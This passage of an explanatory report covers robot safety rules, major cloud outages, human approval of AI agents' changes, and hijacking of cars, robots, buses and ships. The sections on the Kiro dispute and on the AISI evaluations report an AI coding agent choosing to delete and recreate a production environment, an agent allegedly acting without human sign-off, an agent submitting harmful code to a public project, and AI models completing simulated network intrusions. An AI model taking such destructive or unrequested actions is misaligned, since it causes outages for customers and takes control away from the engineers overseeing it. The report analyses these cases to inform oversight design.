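Responsibilities can change after installation. For example, the retailer might want the robots to travel at 2 metres a second instead of 1.5, which would raise the braking distance from 1.1 to 2 metres on the figures used earlier. If the manufacturer had not planned for this, and the robots now need extra scanners that require changes to the safety control system, the speed increase is a "substantial modification". Whoever makes the change takes on a manufacturer's duties for the affected machines. A higher risk alone does not meet the definition, so the retailer could make a floor somewhat more dangerous without taking on those duties. Mondaq's *When AI Gets A Body*, written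 by lawyers who advise on such projects, finds that these roles are often unclear in practice.

Records would help show who changed what. The Regulation requires machines to keep a log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, and records of safety decisions for one year. These are only meant to let manufacturers show an authority that they complied. The Regulation gives neither the retailer nor an injured worker a right to see them.

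### Injuries from the pace of work

None of the four layers protects an employee from a strained shoulder. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025), the main study of this problem, found fewer severe injuries at Amazon's robotic sites but more non-severe ones. The working paper covered more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

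*Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025), from Greenwood's university, George Mason, defines severe injuries as those that cause employees to miss work, including broken bones and bad falls. Non-severe injuries include sprains and repetitive motion problems, which may put someone on lighter duties but do not keep them at home. The increase was especially sharp in busy periods such as Prime Day and the winter holidays.

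Earlier reports had found higher rates of serious injury at Amazon's robotic sites than at its other sites. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, quotes a union-backed report that counted 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers at the robotic sites in 2019, over 54% more than at the others. Engadget reported that the investigative publication Reveal had found a rate 50% higher at the robotic sites for 2016 to 2019.

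These findings may conflict less than they seem to. If "serious" in the earlier reports included injuries that put people on lighter duties, it covered many that Burtch and colleagues call non-severe. Suppose a conventional warehouse has two severe and three non-severe injuries per 100 workers. A robotic one with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones, as in the study, would have 1.2 and 5.3, a total 30% higher. The total would rise whenever the conventional warehouse had more than about half as many non-severe injuries as severe ones.

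Differences between the sites could also explain part of the gap, because Amazon may have put robots in its busiest warehouses or in those that handle different goods. Reveal reported that at one warehouse, in Tracy, California, the serious injury rate nearly quadrupled in the four years after robots arrived. This avoids comparing different sites, but it covers only one warehouse, where other things may also have changed.

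Burtch and colleagues favour a plausible explanation, which is that robots take over the walking and heavy lifting and leave employees with less variety and a faster pace. The researchers also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites described the work as less exhausting, but some reported picking targets two to three times higher than at conventional sites. Amazon has long maintained that it designs for safety. Tye Brady, the chief technologist of Amazon Robotics, told Fortune (2019) that ergonomics was part of its systems from the start.

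A fleet manager influences the pace of work by how quickly it sends shelves to each workstation. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to take account of ergonomic principles that include "avoiding a machine-determined work rate". A manufacturer could comply and still sell to a retailer that sets punishing targets of its own. To find out whether the pace was causing injuries, a retailer could slow the arrival of shelves at randomly chosen workstations, lower the targets there to match, and compare the number of strains with the number at other workstations.

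## Automated changes to cloud and internet networks

If a warehouse's fleet manager runs in a cloud company's data centre, the robots depend on a network that programs reconfigure all day, mostly without a person approving each change. These programs form the network's control plane.

The control plane can fail while the machines it manages keep working. In October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, could not start new virtual machines in its Northern Virginia region for hours. Machines that were already running stayed up, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. A fleet manager running on one of those machines could have kept working if it didn't need more computing power or a service that had failed.

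### Names and routes

To reach a server, a message needs an address and a path. The domain name system (DNS), which Facebook (2021) compares to an address book, translates a name such as example.com into the server's numerical address. The company that owns the name runs servers that provide the official address, and other computers keep a copy for a set time to avoid repeating the lookup.

The internet consists of many separately run networks, so a message often has to cross several to reach its destination. Routers at the edges of these networks use the border gateway protocol (BGP) to advertise which addresses they can reach. Neighbouring networks pass the advertisements on, and routers further away use them to choose a path. If a network withdraws an advertisement, the rest of the internet loses the path to those addresses, even if the servers there are still working.

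AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region for services like DynamoDB, a database that many of its other services rely on. People could not maintain them all by hand. At one record a minute, a person would need more than 3,300 hours to update 200,000 records once.

### What a program may change unasked

A program's permissions are the changes it may make without asking anyone. Operators usually attach permissions to an account or a role, so a program that runs under an engineer's role can change whatever the engineer can.

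Suppose an engineer means to remove ten old servers, but her list mistakenly contains 3,000 that are in use. Working by hand, she removes one every ten seconds, so she has removed six when complaints arrive after a minute. A program with the same permission that removes 50 a second would have removed all 3,000 by then, doing 500 times the damage.

An ordinary script follows steps that an engineer wrote, but an AI agent chooses its own, so whoever grants it a permission cannot list beforehand what it will do with that permission. A narrow permission limits the harm from unforeseen mistakes, much as a fence does around warehouse robots. It also prevents the agent from making useful repairs that require broader access, which tempts engineers to grant more access than a job needs.

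Manual work can also cause widespread damage, because a network can spread a local fault quickly. On 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flight departures across the United States after excess data traffic made its air traffic control network unstable. Investigators identified two possible sources, and a contractor had been installing a new router at one, according to IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* The next day, officials had not established the root cause but had found no evidence that AI was involved.

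### Facebook loses its backbone

The largest outages often result from internal faults rather than attacks. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, attributes that year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 also began internally, during routine maintenance of the fibre-optic backbone that links its data centres.

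A command meant to assess the capacity of Facebook's backbone network disconnected all of it. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company has not published the command or details of the bug, and declined to say more when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool.

Another automated process then made the outage worse. Facebook's DNS servers sit in smaller facilities around the world, and each facility withdraws its BGP advertisements if it cannot reach the data centres. This rule is sensible when one facility has a bad connection, because users can go to another. But when the backbone went down, every facility lost contact with the data centres and withdrew its advertisements. Engineers call this a common cause failure, in which one fault disables several machines or safeguards at once. If the rule had kept the last few facilities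 online, the rest of the internet could still have looked up Facebook's addresses, though it could not have reached the data centres.

Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the network, and their separate emergency network was down too. Many of their repair tools also needed DNS. According to Data Center Dynamics, some employees could not get into their offices. The company sent engineers to the data centres, where they had to get through strict physical security and work on routers designed to be hard to modify.

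They also had to restart services gradually. Individual data centres were drawing tens of megawatts less than usual, and a sudden return to full load could have disrupted the recovery. Facebook had practised for this in "storm" drills, in which it takes a service or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated losing the entire backbone. The outage lasted about six hours (Richard, 2022, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*).

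Facebook concluded that better everyday security was worth a slower recovery from a rare mistake. That reasonably justifies the locked doors and hardened routers, but is a weaker justification for repair tools that stopped working when the company's own DNS failed, because that dependence slowed the engineers and did not necessarily keep anyone out.

### AWS deletes a plan in use

In October 2025, two copies of the same program interfered with each other at AWS. DynamoDB's DNS automation has a Planner, which regularly writes a new plan for directing requests, and three Enactors, which apply the plans. The Enactors run independently in separate zones so that updates continue if one fails.

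The sequence below follows AWS's account, with invented plan numbers.

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in use and begins to apply it, but runs into unusual delays.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B picks up plan 110 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. Enactor B starts a clean-up that deletes plans much older than 110.
4. At the same time, Enactor A finally reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrites plan 110 with plan 100.
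5. The clean-up deletes plan 100, which is now in use. The main address has no servers listed under it, and the inconsistency prevents every Enactor from applying another plan.

Enactor A's check was correct when it ran, but out of date by the time of the overwrite. The clean-up also deleted plans based on their age, even if they were in use. AWS could have prevented the empty record by repeating the check as part of each overwrite, or by blocking deletion of the active plan. Having three Enactors protected DynamoDB against the loss of one, but also made this conflict possible.

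The trouble began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers traced it to DNS within 50 minutes and had repaired the records by 2:25 a.m. Most of the remaining disruption came from other automated systems as they tried to recover.

One of these systems manages the physical servers that run customers' virtual machines. It has to renew a time-limited "lease" on each server, and many leases had expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When it tried to renew them all, the work took so long that renewals timed out and the system queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managing machines, which cleared the queues.

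Later, automated health checks began testing new machines before their network settings had fully arrived. The checks failed even when the equipment was healthy, so the automation removed working capacity, put it back and removed it again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back into service. AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event, 14 and a half hours after it began, though some customers' databases took until the next morning to recover. The company then disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

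### Cloudflare distributes a bad file

Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks some of it, including requests from unwanted bots. A machine learning model scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model relies on a file of "features", the traits it considers. A program rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it rapidly to the whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

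On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and a query that builds the feature file for the company's bot-detection software began to return duplicate entries. The software normally used about 60 features and could accept at most 200. Cloudflare (2025) says the file doubled, which would give only about 120 features, so its account doesn't fully explain how the count passed 200. When the count exceeded that limit, the newer version of the software crashed and visitors saw error pages. An older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so some sites that blocked bots also blocked real people.

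The size check detected the bad file, but the newer software crashed when it could have kept the previous file. Cloudflare had also checked its own file less carefully than it would check something from a customer, and it has since promised to check both with the same care.

The engineers had introduced the database change gradually, which is normally good practice but here made the fault harder to diagnose. If a quarter of the database had the change, each rebuild would have had a 25% chance of producing a bad file, and the chance of at least one bad file in half an hour would have been about 82%. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked more like an attack than an internal error. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted on another company's equipment, also went down.

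The first customer errors appeared at 11:28 UTC, and an automated test detected the problem three minutes later. Engineers were not confident of the cause until 13:37. They stopped the automatic distribution at 14:24, inserted an earlier file that they knew worked, and forced the software to restart. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and the remaining services recovered by 17:06. During much of the outage, most customers couldn't log in to change their settings, because the login page relied on a Cloudflare service that had failed.

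### The dispute over Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported an outage that, unlike these, involved an AI agent free to choose its own repair. The agent was Kiro, an Amazon coding tool that can make changes as well as suggest them. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that AWS engineers had let Kiro make certain changes in mid-December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which a service runs, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Gizmodo reported that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but that the engineer in this case had broader permissions.

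Amazon blamed "misconfigured access controls" and said that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. The company said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending, in one of 39 regions. It also said that no customer contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and called the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

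The two accounts of the December incident differ mostly in what they call the cause. It could be true both that Kiro chose a destructive repair and that the engineer's role allowed it. A narrower role would have prevented the interruption, as Amazon implies, but so would a different choice by the agent. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, but this doesn't show that an engineer would have been as likely to do it, and a person might well have looked for a smaller repair first.

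Amazon and some of its employees disagree more sharply about whether there was a second outage. Employees told the Financial Times that there was one, involving a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. One senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". Outsiders have little evidence for judging these accounts, because the company's review of the Cost Explorer outage was internal. By The Stack's count, AWS publishes only about one full review a year.

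After the December incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that customers use. AWS could have simply corrected the badly configured role if that had been the whole problem, so the new rule suggests that the company no longer wants one person's permission to be enough for such changes. The rule does not show that AI was to blame, since a second person can also catch an engineer's mistake.

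The value of the review depends on what the second person can see. If each reviewer misses 20% of harmful changes and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4%. But if both rely on the same summary from the agent, and it leaves out the danger, the second review may add almost nothing. The Stack noted that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule applies to an agent's access.

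A similar dispute followed in March over Amazon's shopping site. Techzine's *Amazon calls engineers together after AI-related outages* relayed a Financial Times report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that AI had not caused it. The company admitted that its systems had let an engineering team's error have a "broader impact than it should have". That weakness is a problem whether a person or an AI tool makes the error, and a reviewer's approval doesn't limit how far an approved change can spread.

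### From diagnosis to rollback

An operator can divide an agent's work into stages and give the agent different permissions at each stage. Companies combine the stages differently, and an agent may have permission only for the first.

| Stage | What the agent may do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only diagnosis | Read logs and settings, and suggest a cause | The engineers act on a wrong diagnosis |
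| Proposed change | Write a change without applying it | The proposal overlooks a system that depends on the old setting |
| Approval | Proceed after a person agrees | The person doesn't understand the effects |
| Staged release | Apply the change to a few machines, then to more if those stay healthy | The fault appears only in conditions that the early machines don't meet |
| Automatic rollback | Restore the earlier version if errors increase | The earlier version doesn't undo the damage |

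Read-only diagnosis is the easiest use of an agent to justify. At Cloudflare, a read-only agent might have reported that the errors started 23 minutes after a database change. It might also have wrongly suspected an attack, as the engineers did, but it could not have deleted anything.

Staged release limits the harm from a bad change that gets through approval. If an operator with 10,000 servers updates 1% of them first, a change that quickly crashes every server it reaches will crash only 100 before the operator halts the release. Staged release works less well for faults that take time to appear. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* describes a faulty update to the gateway servers that handle traffic for Microsoft's email and office services. Microsoft released the update in stages over several weeks from July 2026, and it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Microsoft's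 load tests had missed the fault partly because they focused on machines with fewer processor cores.

The fault emerged on 12 November, when some servers were out of service, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak (Microsoft, *Post Incident Report*, 2026). Traffic from the servers that failed then moved automatically to the others. This redistribution normally hides a failure from customers, but it can overload the remaining servers if too many fail. In a simplified example, 100 servers can each handle 100 units of traffic, and the total load is 7,000 units. If 14 are out of service, which is close to Microsoft's real proportion, the other 86 carry about 81 units each. If the fault stops another 20, the remaining 66 must carry about 106 each, which is more than they can handle.

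More than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive at the worst point. Undoing the update was not enough to revive them. Engineers had to take servers out of service in batches, restart them, apply a repair, restart them again and reconnect them, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* reports that the outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes. Microsoft said neither an attack nor AI had caused it.

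Rollback is even less useful after a deletion. Restoring an old setting takes seconds if the machine that uses it still exists, but if an agent deletes an environment, people may have to rebuild it. Operators therefore have good reason to let an agent change settings on its own without giving it permission to delete.

### Approval without time to check

In late 2026, AI tools were finding security flaws faster than companies could test the repairs. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to outages at banks and in an internal system at the National Security Agency. Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch "sees a recommendation,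 not the systems it touches".

This puts the approver in much the same position as Ben, the warehouse supervisor with a stop button and an uninformative screen. Suppose an approver receives 120 proposed changes in an eight-hour shift and needs 20 minutes to check each one properly. She can check only 24 of them. For the other 96, she must trust the agent, guess, or let them wait.

The reviewer can stop any change, since none goes ahead without her and she needs no special knowledge to refuse. But if she can't tell a harmful change from a safe one, she can prevent harm reliably only by refusing everything she hasn't checked. Doing so would give her real control, but on these numbers it would hold up four-fifths of the work. If her employer expects her to clear the queue, she doesn't really have this option, and her approval of the unchecked changes mostly determines who gets the blame. More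 time would help, though even an unhurried reviewer can become complacent after hundreds of sound proposals.

The operator can instead ask a human reviewer to approve limits in advance, rather than each repair. For example, an agent might be allowed to restart up to 5% of the servers in an hour but not to delete anything, and a separate program would stop the work if errors rose above 1%. The reviewer could spend a day examining these limits because no repair would be waiting for an answer. Baum and colleagues propose this approach for AI agents generally. It relies on the power to set the task and its limits. The operator should enforce the limits through the agent's permissions, not only through its instructions, so that they hold even when the agent misjudges the situation.

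Some patches are urgent. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams can't always test every update fully, because attackers exploit known flaws. He compared the disruption to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is better than letting it collapse. The comparison supports patching quickly, but it also supports some testing, since a city would inspect the repair before reopening the bridge.

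Whether a company should test a patch before installing it depends on the risks of installing it untested and of waiting. Suppose an untested patch has a 5% chance of causing a 20-hour outage, which is an expected downtime of one hour, and a day of testing would remove this risk. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker will use the flaw it fixes during that day and cause a 500-hour outage, the expected downtime from waiting is five hours, so the company should patch at once. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected downtime is half an hour, and the company should test first.

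## Control taken without permission

An attacker who exploits an unpatched flaw in a network that directs cars or robots could gain the power to set a machine's task, command it, stop it or change its software, each of which is a form of control. People can also gain such a power without breaking in. A supplier may keep access to a machine after selling it so that it can install updates, and an outsider can transmit false signals that the machine accepts as real. These routes need different defences, because a strong password may keep an intruder out but won't stop a supplier that already has one, or prevent a ship's receiver from accepting a plausible false signal.

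### From one Jeep to a whole fleet

The best-known intrusion into a car was a demonstration in July 2015. Security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, working from Miller's house, interfered with a Jeep Cherokee while Andy Greenberg, a Wired reporter who had agreed to the test, drove it on a highway in St. Louis. They got in through the entertainment system's mobile connection and from there reached the network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. They disabled the accelerator on the highway and later, in a car park, the brakes at low speed. They could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse.

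The researchers had only partial control of the car, but many other cars had the same flaw, and Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles within days. The mobile carrier also blocked the researchers' route through its network, which protected cars immediately. Repairs took longer because Fiat Chrysler could not update the cars remotely and instead posted USB sticks to their owners.

Intruders can now take some control of a car by attacking its maker's website rather than the car itself. In January 2025 Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a website that Subaru's employees used to manage connected cars. An intruder who knew little more than a customer's name could have unlocked the car, started its engine and seen where it had been for the past year, but could not have steered or braked it through the website. In August 2025 Eaton Zveare reported a flaw in another carmaker's dealer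 website that would also have let an intruder unlock cars.

Researchers have found similar weaknesses in robots. In 2025 a researcher who publishes as BobDaHacker reported that the servers of Pudu Robotics, which makes delivery robots for restaurants and hospitals, checked whether users had logged in but not whether they were allowed to control a particular robot. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found a flaw in Unitree's walking robots that could have let an attack spread from one robot to the next by short-range radio. In February 2026 a hobbyist who wanted to steer his own DJI robot vacuum discovered that DJI's server had given him access to about 7,000 others.

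The vacuum cleaners show why a fleet server is a more valuable target than one machine. Suppose an attacker needs ten hours to break into one robotaxi. Breaking into 4,000 separately would take 40,000 hours. If breaking into the server that directs them takes 1,000 hours, that is 15 minutes per car. The attacker may not have to defeat the cars' own defences either, because the cars are built to carry out the server's commands.

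A central server is also easier to guard and repair than thousands of cars. Subaru fixed its website within a day of hearing about the flaw, whereas some Jeep owners presumably never installed the update from their USB sticks. Connecting machines to a server makes the worst attack much worse but can shorten the time a known flaw goes unfixed.

### The security of assistance centres

A robotaxi company's assistance centre is a similarly attractive target, because its staff can influence any car that requests help. At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Senator Markey said that Waymo's use of staff abroad created "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, replied that nobody could hack into a car and drive it remotely, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026).

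The companies' letters to Markey give more detail. Most mention encryption and a login that needs more than a password. Waymo limits each account to the tasks its holder is certified for, so one stolen account should not open every tool. May Mobility's cars reject expired commands, which makes it harder for an attacker to record a valid command and send it again later. Tesla's remote staff can connect to a car only when Tesla's software assigns it to them, though they can then unlock the doors, restart systems or change the destination.

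Peña's answer covers remote driving, but SecureWorld points out that it leaves open whether someone could tamper with the advice. The school bus incident in Austin, where a Waymo car drove on after an assistant gave a wrong answer, suggests that this matters. An intruder who could send the same answer might get the same result without driving the car remotely.

An intruder could also cause trouble by blocking all replies. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a place to pull over. During the San Francisco blackout, however, late replies alone left cars standing at junctions across the city. Waymo has four centres and moves work between them if one fails. This protects against a fire or power cut at one site, but less well against an attack on software that all four share (a common cause failure).

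TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit of Waymo covered cybersecurity as well as training. For the other companies, the public has only their own descriptions of their defences. The public can learn little from a list of precautions about how long they would withstand a skilled attacker. The companies have some reason not to disclose this, since the details would help an attacker.

### The bus maker's SIM card

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in a disused mine, away from outside signals. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus had a Romanian SIM card, through which Yutong could reach the control system for the battery and power supply. Yutong used this access for diagnostics and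 software updates. Ruter wrote that the maker could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. The VDL bus could not receive updates remotely.

Some reports went further than Ruter did. Fortune (2025) wrote that the test of the buses "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", and electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) quotes a German outlet's claim that 850 buses could be remotely controlled from China. In its account, Ruter describes access that could be misused. It does not describe anyone stopping a bus by remote command, and it does not mention remote steering.

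Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's explanation that no physical connection links the bus's communications unit to its steering, propulsion or brakes. Yutong also said it installs updates only with the operator's approval, and that these updates affect only comfort, displays and diagnostics.

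This answers the claim that somebody in China could drive the bus, which Ruter had not made. It is a weaker answer to what Ruter found, because a bus will stop if its battery system shuts down, even if nobody can control the brakes remotely. Yutong and Ruter also disagree about which systems the connection can reach. An independent laboratory could settle that by sending commands through the communications unit and recording which systems respond.

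The test was a poor comparison between Chinese and European buses, because the Dutch bus was three years older. Sustainable Bus notes that remote updates are also arriving on European models, such as a new Mercedes coach. Suppliers everywhere want them because, as the Jeep recall showed, each vehicle's repair otherwise has to be sent by post or done in a workshop.

Intruders can also exploit a supplier's access. Ruter says that experts found flaws in an update platform used by Yutong and other companies, and that the platform's provider has since fixed them. Anyone who exploited those flaws might have gained access to the buses without Yutong's knowledge.

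Ruter kept its buses and began restricting the connection. The bus has only one channel between its critical systems and the outside world, so Ruter can disconnect it fairly easily. Ruter can also hold back incoming updates and examine them before they reach the bus. This delays urgent security repairs too, and an examiner may not recognise a harmful change in unfamiliar software. Ruter expects buses to become harder to isolate as makers add driver assistance and automation that tie their systems more closely together.

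A US Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bars passenger vehicles whose communication or automated driving software has certain links to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. A similar ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. The rule covers only vehicles up to about 4.5 tonnes, so it doesn't apply to city buses like Ruter's. Waymo, which puts its own driving computers into vans from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, told Markey that it strongly supports the rule.

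The best argument for such a rule is that a government can order companies under its jurisdiction to misuse access they obtained honestly, and inspecting their current software can't rule out a future order. The rule protects much less against mistakes and break-ins, which can happen to a supplier in any country. It also leaves an American carmaker with the same power over its customers' cars that Yutong has over Ruter's buses, and perhaps more.

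### False signals at sea

A ship's satellite receiver works out its position by timing radio signals from satellites about 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are very weak when they arrive, so a transmitter much closer to the ship can interfere with them without anyone entering the ship's systems. Jamming drowns out the real signals and leaves the receiver without a position, while spoofing imitates them and gives it a false one. Jamming and spoofing often go together, according to Ramsey Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation, in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. A receiver that has lost the real signals searches for replacements and may lock onto louder false ones.

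On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Sudan to Jeddah, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. Ships in the area had reported hours of satellite interference the day before. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) says the ship's broadcast position had made large jumps and at one point put it some 80 kilometres inland. Nobody was hurt, but salvage took more than five weeks, according to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*.

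Two companies that analyse ship movements, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed GPS interference for the grounding of the MSC Antonia in the Red Sea. Schuler (2025), in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding*, quotes a Pole Star captain who calls the interference jamming but describes spoofing, in which a receiver accepts fake signals as genuine. MSC, the ship's operator, had not confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*.

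The tracking data are good evidence that the ship's receiver had false positions, but weaker evidence of why the ship ran aground. No officer would believe for long that the ship was 80 kilometres inland. The crew could still have lost track of its real position, as Down To Earth suggests, but they had radar and, depending on the visibility, a view from the bridge to check their position. An official investigation could establish whether they used them. Interference is the most likely explanation for the accident, and poor cross-checking may well have contributed.

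A small error in a ship's reported position can be more dangerous than a large one because it looks plausible. In 2013 Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas, with the owner's permission, used false satellite signals to lead a large yacht off its course. The crew thought the yacht was drifting and corrected for it. Steering software that relied on satellite positions alone could be deceived in the same way. If the software is keeping a ship in the middle of a channel 300 metres wide and a false signal shifts the reported position 200 metres to the east, it will steer 200 metres west to correct the error. The ship will then be 50 metres outside the channel, while the display shows it exactly on course.

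A false satellite position also misleads other ships, because large ships broadcast their identity and position over the automatic identification system (AIS), which takes the position from the satellite receiver. Humphreys told Scientific American, in *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, that this is the real danger in the strait. An experienced crew will usually notice that its own position is wrong, but then has to avoid other ships whose reported positions are wrong too.

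Armed forces interfere with GPS signals to counter drones and missiles, and commercial ships in the area are affected as a side effect, as Hunt (2026) explains in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming*. Most of this interference gives nobody control of a merchant ship. Fake AIS contacts come closer to doing so. BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026) reports that attackers have placed them near a ship's route to make it change course or speed in a way that suits the attackers. The guidance tells crews to give priority to what they see and what the radar shows. An autonomous ship would need to do the same, because if its software steered around every AIS contact, anyone with a transmitter could change its course.

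### Counting the affected ships

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a Georgia Tech study, is the first global measurement of its kind. Researchers searched AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels for movements no ship could make, and found 31 areas where satellite positions were persistently abnormal. At least 22 of these areas showed strong evidence of wide-area spoofing, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026). The Red Sea showed such activity months before the MSC Antonia ran aground.

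Counts of incidents vary far more. Windward found interference on more than 1,100 ships on 28 February 2026, the day that year's war in Iran began. Hunt reports that Lloyd's List Intelligence, another data company, counted 655 vessels from that day to 3 March. Windward's *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat* estimates 978,000 jamming events in the first quarter of 2026, or about 10,900 a day, 98% of them in the Middle East Gulf. By the third quarter, Windward's average had fallen to 5,131 a day, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*.

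Windward's count of affected vessels is harder to believe. It rose from about 6,700 in the last quarter of 2025 to 124,235 in the third quarter of 2026, which would be a third of all the vessels in the Georgia Tech study. The company may have changed what it counts as an affected vessel. *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), which describes a detection tool, acknowledges that AIS data alone cannot prove spoofing. The tool flagged events around Amsterdam and Stockholm that may have been data errors.

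Accidents are much rarer than incidents of interference. Faragher counted two groundings and one collision caused by interference in 2025, which cost about $100 million in total. Ships usually avoid accidents because somebody aboard can look out of the window or at the radar, so these figures are a poor guide to how an uncrewed ship would fare.

GPS interference also happens outside wars. On the night of 29 January 2026, at least seven ships approaching Los Angeles and Long Beach had false or missing positions, and one large container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026) report in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* that officials identified a GPS test as the likely cause. The weather was clear, and all the ships reached port safely.

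### What AI changes

AI can reduce the time and skill an intrusion takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well advanced AI models can break into simulated networks. One of these networks imitates a company's and takes 32 steps to break into fully. In ten attempts in 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished three times and completed 22 steps on average, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished in two of ten attempts.

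At that point no model had completed a second simulation, which imitates an industrial control system and is closer to the machines that move ships and robots. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that a version of Mythos did so in May, and finished the company network in six of ten attempts. This source is fairly weak, but its account fits the AISI's own view that the capability is advancing quickly.

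These results are less alarming for a well-defended company than they sound. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* explains that the simulated networks had no staff defending them and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

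Defenders could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model completes a 32-step attack 60% of the time when no one is defending, and that defenders would have a 5% chance of catching it at each step. Its chance of getting through all 32 steps unnoticed is about 19%, so its success rate falls to roughly 12%. Real attackers would try harder to avoid detection, and a 12% success rate may be enough for one that can easily try again.

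AI agents under test have also reached real outside systems with no human attacker involved. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that an agent in an AISI evaluation submitted harmful code to a public software project, where a reviewer rejected it.

Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which the institute had models look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. Whether this favours defenders depends on how fast they can fix what the models find. A cloud company may be able to correct a setting the same day, but a shipping company may have to wait until the ship is in port, and a robot maker may first have to show that the robot still stops for people after the software is repaired.

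### Defences inside the machine

A designer can separate the network that connects to the outside world from the one that moves the machine. The Jeep's brakes did not need the entertainment system's mobile connection, so a better barrier between the two systems would have confined Miller and Valasek to the radio. Complete separation is difficult in a robotaxi because its driving software needs maps and advice from outside. The designer can still restrict what crosses the barrier, for example by allowing a suggested path but never a brake command.

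To protect the software itself, the developer uses a secret key to digitally sign each update, and the machine installs only updates with a valid signature. This blocks updates from anyone without the key, but not harmful updates that the developer signs by mistake or on a government's orders, or that an intruder signs with a stolen key.

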